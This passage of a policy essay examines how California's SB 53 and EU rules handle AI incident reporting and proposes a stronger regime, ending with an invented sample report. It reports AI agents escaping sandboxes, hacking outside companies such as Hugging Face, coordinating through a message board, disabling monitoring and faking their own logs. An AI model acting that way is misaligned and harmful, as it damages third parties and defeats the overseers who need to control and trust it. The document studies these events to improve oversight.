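A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow definition to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 is not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. The general principle is sensible, because AI companies suffer phishing attacks and stolen passwords like any other business, and a small office would learn little about AI from reports of them. But in this case the company's own models carried out the attack, and a law could require reports of such attacks without covering ordinary breaches.

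Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public can't check because the reports are confidential, and even the annual summaries that start in 2027 may not settle the question.

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The Hugging Face incident produced a lot of this evidence, but under the state's interpretation of the law, the reporting duty did not require any of it to be disclosed.

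Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI and others opposed it. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but the bill would also have required annual outside audits. An auditor might have asked about the signs that OpenAI's team saw in May, although nobody can know whether that would have stopped the attack.

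### Incidents that came out later

When KQED reported on the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped containment. KQED warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had such incidents without disclosing them. Google and Meta each later confirmed one. The table draws on Mission Local and on *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News.

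| Developer | What happened | How the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it |
| OpenAI | An agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it after a call with OpenAI's chief executive |
| OpenAI | Agents tried to hack a US Education Department website and failed | Transluce, an AI research lab, found it |
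| Anthropic | Models hacked three organisations during tests | Anthropic announced it |
| Meta | A model hacked another company during a test | Meta announced it |
| Google | A model hacked three companies during a test in May | Google confirmed it after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal* |

Developers voluntarily disclosed only two of these six incidents. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the incident in his country, although his government said that nobody's personal information had been accessed. Meta announced its incident a week after Anthropic disclosed a problem with the same kind of test environment. Publicity about one incident may have encouraged other companies to check their own records, or to announce what they already knew before a journalist did.

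The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents also all occurred in tests run by the security start-up Irregular. OpenAI separately disclosed that a configuration error in tests run by Irregular had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet. A regulator that received a report from each developer could have noticed the connection and warned Irregular's other customers. Instead, the connection emerged gradually from company announcements and press reports. It is unclear when each developer learned what had happened, so faster reporting might not have prevented the later incidents.

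The number of incidents that nobody has described in public is probably much larger. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Losing control could mean anything from a brief, harmless connection to the internet to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Without a description of each case, the figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, but it suggests that the published incidents are a small and unrepresentative sample.

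### The campaign for a stronger law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a rule forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

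OpenAI's proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it left out some of the most informative events. It would not have covered the agents' messages to one another in May or their takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster in July, because neither compromised another company's information. A developer whose agents had defeated its internal controls would not have had to report this unless they also threatened another company's controls.

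Some observers suspected that the request would mainly hurt OpenAI's rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argued that the cost of extra staff and monitoring could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. He also accepted that the protections might be needed. OpenAI had made much the same argument about costs a year earlier, when it warned Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb compliance costs that large firms can.

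The concern is more convincing for monitoring than for reporting. OpenAI said its new safeguards took substantial engineering work and computing power and delayed its research. Writing a short incident report takes very little work by comparison. Few small companies can afford to train a model large enough for SB 53 to cover, although a broader law could eventually cover more of them.

On 18 September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider widening the definition of critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as those that developers had recently reported. A state official had testified five weeks before the order that the attack was not reportable, and the wider definition was meant to cover attacks like it. Kuang (2026)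 noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order also revived the idea of a "kill switch" for frontier models, which Newsom had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and state authority to order an emergency shutdown among them. Until the legislature acts on them, a developer whose agents carried out the same attack could still rely on the state's August interpretation and not report the incident.

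### The lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

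The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation that preceded the suit. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

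His complaint has some merit. OpenAI had published more about its failures than the law required, and Boone reports that the lawsuit cites some of those publications, including the company's October disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. A rival that watched the case might reasonably decide to publish less about its own failures.

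But OpenAI's openness should not protect it from liability if the allegations are true, since the attack harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in causing it. Other states have also pressed the company for answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that blames the attack on a lack of safeguards and oversight. According to Mission Local, members of Congress also demanded key records, with little success.

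### The European inquiries

OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The EU's reporting duty does not depend on a death or injury, so a European regulator received a notice about the attack by OpenAI's models. California's law, as the state interpreted it, did not cover the attack, even though OpenAI is a Californian company.

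The notice did not guarantee that anyone outside OpenAI would learn from the attack. GovAI points out that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. However, the European Commission can demand more information, and its enforcement powers began less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Act has a gap much like the one KQED saw in California's law, and a developer might not have to report an attack that its model carried out during a test.

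## What an error-reporting regime for frontier AI would require

California is likely to reconsider its incident reporting rules early in 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on AI safety legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Newsom, the outgoing governor, plans an order to help state agencies implement new AI rules faster (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

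Lawmakers have few AI incident-reporting laws to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that leaves out the United States and China, found 27 provisions that imposed or recommended a duty to report serious incidents, and 78 cases where it looked for such a provision and found none. Older industries have more experience with incident reporting, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared nine of them, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and rail.

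### What should trigger a report

Even the EU's reporting duty, which is broader than California's, can miss serious incidents. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the EU's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research group that also published Arnold and Llerena's analysis.

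According to LawAI, part of the problem is that lawmakers wrote the AI Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The only harm in the definition that plausibly fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face is "serious harm to property", and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

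For California, LawAI proposes a list of events that a developer can observe. It would have to report whenever:

- someone gains access to, changes or copies the weights of an unreleased model without authorisation
- a model circumvents its developer's controls
- a model carries out a cyberattack on its own
- an incident damages or disrupts critical infrastructure

None of these depends on an injury or a judgement about catastrophic risk. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. LawAI would also require reports of near misses and of anything else the developer considers important to public safety, public health or national security.

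*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the working group that advised Newsom on AI policy, recommended starting more narrowly, with a tightly defined set of harms, then reviewing the reports and widening the criteria if necessary. It warned that reporting systems with very broad criteria have sometimes buried useful reports in noise. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that the first definition was too narrow, so this approach is closer to LawAI's position than it looks.

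SB 53 covers a narrow set of reportable events and provides no easy way to expand it. LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to add events by regulation. The advocacy group ARI argues that any federal law should give an agency the same power, because Congress can take years to update a statute even when members agree on the change.

A wider reporting trigger might produce many trivial reports, because near misses are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

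There are few frontier developers. If ten of them each reported 80 losses of control a year, about as many as OpenAI has admitted to, the state would receive 800 reports, under a tenth of the 9,100 crash reports NHTSA expects annually. The comparison is rough because nobody has published the period OpenAI's figure covers and because companies are running more agents all the time.

The phrase "circumvents its developer's controls" is more likely to cause a flood of reports. A coding agent that cannot write to one folder will often try another, and a developer could see this thousands of times a day. The law could require a full report only when an agent leaves its assigned environment, reaches someone else's system, gains access to model weights or disables monitoring. Developers could report blocked attempts as a monthly total.

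A developer running a safety test may encourage a model to escape from one sandbox into a second, sealed one. The developer should have to report the test only if the model escapes the second sandbox too. If the second sandbox holds, the developer learns something useful without endangering anyone.

The law also has to define what counts as a single incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. If 700 agents join one attack, the regulator would learn little more from 700 reports than from one. A sensible rule would be to require one report for each underlying cause, stating the number of agents affected.

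### An early notice, then a full report

Wei and Heim suggest phased reports for severe incidents, because a single deadline would be either too late for anyone to respond or too early for the developer to understand what happened. The developer first sends a notice so that officials can decide whether they need to act, then adds the results of its investigation later. The EU's Code of Practice already uses phased reporting.

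Proposals differ on how soon the first notice should be due. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Arnold and Llerena think many events, including the attack on Hugging Face, could be reported on a more relaxed timetable. If fast reporting would interfere with containing an incident, they would accept a minimal notice first and a full account once the developer has resolved it.

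Early notices will often be wrong. An escape can look like an ordinary outage for days, and a company that fears punishment for a mistaken first account will have its lawyers write a vague one. The law should let developers mark a notice as preliminary and correct honest mistakes without penalty. It should still punish deliberate omissions, like Cruise's failure to mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

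The full report has to be compulsory, or the developer's first guess may become the permanent record. Thirty days would usually be long enough to find the immediate cause, with updates after that if the investigation continues. The deadline should run from when staff responsible for the system have good reason to suspect an incident. If it ran only from when senior managers learned of the problem, a company could delay the report by keeping them uninformed.

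### The facts needed to learn from an event

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed standard components for an incident report. As Sidhu and colleagues summarise them, these are the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. CSET counts near misses as incidents and recommends that governments mandate the format so that analysts can compare reports from different companies.

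The technical data are the hardest part to specify for AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al., 2025) divides the causes of an agent's failure into three groups: the system, including its training; the context, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent could use.

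A report that an agent deleted a customer database would not help anyone choose a remedy unless it also included the cause. If the agent followed instructions hidden in a web page, the developer might need a better filter against them. If the agent misread a request to delete one record, more training might help, or a rule that a person must confirm every deletion. If the customer had given the agent permissions it did not need, the quickest fix would be to remove them.

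Arnold and Llerena list questions that a good report on the Hugging Face attack would answer. Several concern the model and its test: how difficult the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the task created, and how the model's safeguards differed from those on public versions. Others concern the company, such as how it detected the breach, how quickly it warned those affected, and whether it had seen anything similar before. The last question is especially valuable because the answer can reveal a fault in how the company shares information internally, which a software change would not fix.

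A developer can answer these questions only if the evidence survives. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the three state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. LawAI proposes keeping evidence for five years. The requirement should include at least one record that agents cannot edit, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their own logs.

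Detailed logs can contain users' private conversations and a company's technical secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text. Reporters would instead choose from categories broad enough that each covers several incidents, which would make any one company or user harder to identify.

Reporting incidents only by category works for a public database but would leave out much of what other developers need. They would not learn from the category "containment failure" that agents had coordinated through a message board. Requiring both categories and a written narrative would be better, with the categories open to the public and the narrative restricted to the regulator and anyone who needs it to prevent a similar failure.

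### How much the agents were used

A count of escapes means little without the number of agent runs, where a run is one agent working on one task from start to finish. The closest proposal to reporting that number comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who suggest that companies hosting models could regularly publish figures on downloads, queries or users. They note that developers scored an average of only 15% for openness about the downstream impact of their models in a 2024 index, the lowest of any area it covered.

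Those figures would describe public use, but many of the 2026 incidents happened during training and testing. Regulators therefore need internal figures too, and they need to know what the agents could reach. In the invented example below, all of Developer B's escapes happened on machines connected to a network.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escapes in the quarter | 12 | 12 |
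| All agent runs | 400,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Escapes per 100,000 runs | 3 | 0.2 |
| Runs on networked machines | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Escapes per 100,000 networked runs | 3 | 6 |

On networked machines, Developer B's agents escaped twice as often as Developer A's. Dividing escapes by total runs instead makes Developer B look 15 times safer, because most of its agents had no network to escape through.

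Developers could object that these numbers would show rivals how much research they do, which is a reason to give exact figures only to the regulator and publish rounded ones. Developers could also lower their apparent rate by splitting one long task into many short runs. This would be easier to spot if they reported the total hours that agents worked as well as the number of runs.

### Routes for victims, staff and researchers

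Developers will not notice every failure themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Aviation also relies on many sources for reports of collisions with birds and other wildlife. Wei and Heim report that one study estimated that 91% of these collisions reached the regulator's reporting systems, and that at least ten sources contributed besides the main one.

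Victims usually complain to the business they dealt with. In a European Commission poll of consumers, 81% of those who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer, and only 10% a government agency. A state portal will therefore miss most complaints unless deployers have to pass serious ones to the developer. Victims also need one place to report, since few will know which company built the model. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this for oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies, and forwards each report to the right agency.

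Staff may know about a failure that their employer has decided not to report. Bommasani and colleagues ask whether whistleblower protection should extend to contractors, and to people who report a serious risk that violates company policy but no law. Both extensions would be useful for frontier AI, because outside firms run some of the most dangerous tests and few laws govern how they run them. The main drawback is that companies may need extra reporting channels for people they do not employ.

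Many companies' terms of service prohibit the kind of testing that finds safety flaws, so an outside researcher who reports one risks losing access or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for good-faith research. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, combines this protection with standard flaw reports, rules of conduct for researchers, and a system for sending a report to everyone affected. Such a system is important because a method of bypassing one model's safeguards often works on others.

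A flaw is a weakness that could cause an incident, so flaw reports need not go through the same channel as incident reports. Separating them would also help with the irrelevant reports that open channels attract. Wei and Heim warn that product complaints can overwhelm a reporting system and that anonymous reports are hard to follow up. A confidential channel, in which the office knows the reporter's identity but the employer does not, would usually work better than an anonymous one.

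### Candour and punishment in aviation

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation but has NASA run its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes identifying details and looks for hazards. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, including information not available from any other source, according to Wei and Heim.

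Under its own rules, the FAA cannot use a report to NASA as evidence against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still make a formal finding. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot sent the report within ten days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

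Neither protection covers accidents or criminal offences. A pilot also loses the protection from penalties if the event shows a lack of competence or qualifications. A pilot can therefore report drifting to the wrong altitude by mistake fairly safely, but cannot use a report to escape the consequences of crashing or flying drunk.

Operators must separately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents. The two systems coexist because they collect different information. A crash leaves wreckage and often victims, so the authorities would probably learn of it anyway, and immunity would mainly protect people who ought to answer for it. But when a pilot corrects a wrong turn in time, the only record may be the pilot's memory, so immunity is worth offering to get information that the authorities could not easily get otherwise.

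Aviation's model has not always worked in other industries. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. Developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and the industry has almost no unions of the kind that help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

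ASRS and SB 53 also differ in who makes the report. ASRS protects an individual who fears for their licence, while SB 53 applies to a company that fears lawsuits and bad publicity. A close copy of ASRS would suit an engineer who misconfigured a sandbox and noticed before anything escaped, but it would help the engineer's employer less.

Still, mandatory reporting can include some protection for those who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting without punishing the people who report. LawAI suggests that the EU's AI Office could treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than sanctioning them.

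The incentive can be written as a comparison. Let *r* be what reporting a near miss costs the company, *D* the loss it suffers if the event comes out some other way, *F* the fine for hiding it, and *q* the chance that it comes out. A company that cares only about money will report if

*r* < *q* × (*D* + *F*)

Without protection, *r* is about equal to *D*, because the company suffers the same consequences whoever reveals the event. Suppose *D* is $2 million and *F* is $1 million, California's maximum.

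| Protection for reporters | Chance that a hidden event comes out | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 10% | $2 million | $300,000 | Hide |
| No | 50% | $2 million | $1.5 million | Hide |
| No | 80% | $2 million | $2.4 million | Report |
| Yes | 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 | Report |

Without protection, the fine would have to exceed $18 million for reporting to be cheaper than hiding an event with a 10% chance of discovery. The existing fine is enough if companies have protection and lose it by hiding the event.

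Protection for companies that report incidents should have exclusions like those in aviation. It should not apply if the incident harmed an outsider, if the company knowingly ignored the danger, or if its report left out important facts. The regulator should still be able to order a correction. Under these rules, OpenAI could not have used a report to avoid liability for the attack on Hugging Face, but it could have reported the warning signs in May with little legal risk.

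### Investigating incidents and finding missing reports

Protection does not make a company look for failures. A developer that does not monitor its agents has nothing to report, and each monitor it adds may find another incident. Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep fewer records because they fear a court will use them.

LawAI would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law requires a company to report what its risk assessments find but sets no minimum standard for looking, the company has a reason to look less hard. "Reasonable" is vague, but an auditor could test a company's procedures by staging a harmless model escape and checking whether the company noticed.

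Every report should state who discovered the incident and how, because this helps the regulator judge the developer's monitoring. If a developer finds 19 of its 20 reported incidents itself, its monitoring probably works, but the regulator should ask why if victims and journalists find most of them first.

Regulators also need records that don't come from the developer. They could compare the developer's reports with complaints from victims and with incidents recorded by cloud providers and testing contractors. They could also inspect a random sample of the developer's logs. If every developer filed regularly, even with nothing to report, regulators could spot a missing report more easily.

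Companies can also exploit gaps in the wording. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies did not report breaches in which thieves also took the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. An exemption for "evaluations" in an AI law could become a similar loophole unless legislators define it tightly.

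Someone has to be able to question a report once it arrives. LawAI proposes giving Cal OES the power to demand records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, examine the developer's systems with outside experts, and publish the findings. With these powers, the state could have pursued the questions that OpenAI kept out of the outside researchers' inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

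It is less certain whether a state emergency office could do this well. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead when an incident raises national security concerns, because states often lack the expertise. California could partly fill the gap with outside specialists. According to the Governor of California, two recently signed state laws create a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems.

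Investigators should arguably also be separate from the people who impose fines. The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot regulate airlines, and Wei and Heim list this as one reason companies cooperate with it. In California, Cal OES could investigate while the attorney general continues to handle penalties. The separation would work only if the law limited what investigators could share with the attorney general, perhaps with an exception for deliberate concealment.

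### What to publish, and when

Incident reports can help other developers avoid the same failure only if their findings are shared, but SB 53 does not let Cal OES share the reports with other companies. LawAI proposes letting the state send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability, share reports with federal and other state agencies, and promptly publish urgent findings in anonymised form.

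Developers worry that error reports will leak secrets, and some of the danger is real. A precise account of how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent do the same. The usual practice in computer security is to warn the people who can fix a flaw, then publish the details after they have had time to fix it. SB 53 already forbids Cal OES from including in its annual summary anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

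Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing facts competitors already know does a developer little harm, and that developers can safely give more sensitive material to a government with good information security. That security matters because a state office that collected descriptions of every unfixed weakness in frontier models would be an obvious target for hackers. The office should therefore store as little technical detail as it can and leave the full logs with the developer, under an order to preserve them.

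There are so few frontier developers that anonymity will be harder to achieve than in aviation, where NASA can conceal one pilot's identity among many thousands. A more honest rule would name the company when an incident affects outsiders. For internal near misses, the regulator could combine reports from several developers and publish them without names, which would give companies less reason to hide near misses.

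### The cost to smaller developers

Monitoring costs far more than filing reports, so a start-up could reasonably complain that it would have to build much the same monitoring as a company with a thousand times its revenue.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. Exempting small companies based on staff numbers or revenue would be simple, and makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups. But these are poor measures of danger, because a company with 30 employees could train a model capable of serious cyberattacks. A threshold based on training compute may also miss dangerous models, since better algorithms are likely, LawAI expects, to produce models that match today's frontier with less compute than SB 53's threshold.

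Reducing the reporting work for small developers would be better than exempting them. All developers of models with dangerous capabilities would send the early notice, which takes perhaps an hour. Small developers could get more time for the full report and free help from the state with the investigation. A business that only uses another company's model would just have to tell that company what went wrong.

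Governments can save companies some work by agreeing on one reporting form. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another, according to Wei and Heim. Frontier developers already face three state laws and the EU's rules. If one report satisfied all four, it could take less time to complete than several slightly different ones, even if it were stricter.

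### A sample report

The form below covers an incident at an invented company, Example Labs. An agent reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed, but did no damage. SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report, since nobody was hurt and the risk of a catastrophe hardly changed. The last column shows who would see each answer.

**Part 1: early notice, due within 72 hours and filed on 12 March 2027**

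| Question | Answer | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is reporting? | Example Labs, head of security | Regulator |
| When did it happen? | 9 March 2027 | Regulator; public sees the quarter |
| When did staff first suspect it? | 11 March, 09:40 | Regulator |
| Which trigger applies? | A model circumvented a control and left its assigned environment | Public |
| What happened, as far as you know? | An agent repairing a piece of software reached a public website. The test environment should have had no internet access. | Regulator |
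| Is it still happening? | No. Staff shut down the environment at 10:15 on 11 March. | Regulator |
| Has anyone come to harm? | Not as far as we know | Public |
| Could other companies have the same problem? | Possibly. The agent got out through a widely used type of download server. | Regulator, which decides whether to send an alert |

**Part 2: full report, due within 30 days and filed on 9 April 2027**

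| Question | Answer | Who sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model was involved? | A coding model still in training, version 0.7 | Regulator; public sees "unreleased model" |
| What was its task? | To repair a program that would not run. It scored points only for complete success. | Regulator and other developers |
| Had you switched off any safeguards? | Yes, the filter that blocks hacking, as is normal in this test | Regulator and other developers |
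| How did it get out? | The server was meant to supply approved software packages but forwarded requests to any address. After 31 failed repairs, the agent used it to download a solution from a public website. | Regulator and other developers |
| Did the model hide what it did? | Unclear. It described the request in its log as a "package download", which may have been a mistake. | Regulator and other developers |
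| Who discovered it, and how? | A network engineer noticed unusual traffic. Our automated monitor checked only direct connections and missed it. | Public, in summary |
| Were there earlier warnings? | Yes. An engineer questioned the server's settings on 14 January. The team closed the query without changing them. | Regulator; public sees "yes" |
| How many runs were affected? | Three, not one as we first thought, out of 48,000 in this environment since 4 January (1 in 16,000) | Regulator; public sees a rounded rate |
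| How long did those 48,000 runs last? | 22,000 agent-hours in total | Regulator |
| What happened outside the company? | The agents read public pages. They did not log in anywhere or change anything. | Public |
| What evidence have you kept? | The agents' transcripts, a copy of the model, and server logs that agents cannot edit. We will keep them until April 2032. | Regulator |
| What have you corrected? | The server now accepts only approved addresses. A manager must approve the closure of any safety query. | Public |
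| How did you test the correction? | We repeated the three tasks 200 times each. Agents tried the old route 41 times and the server refused every request. | Regulator and other developers |
| What do you still not know? | Whether the model would find another way out if it had more time | Regulator and other developers |
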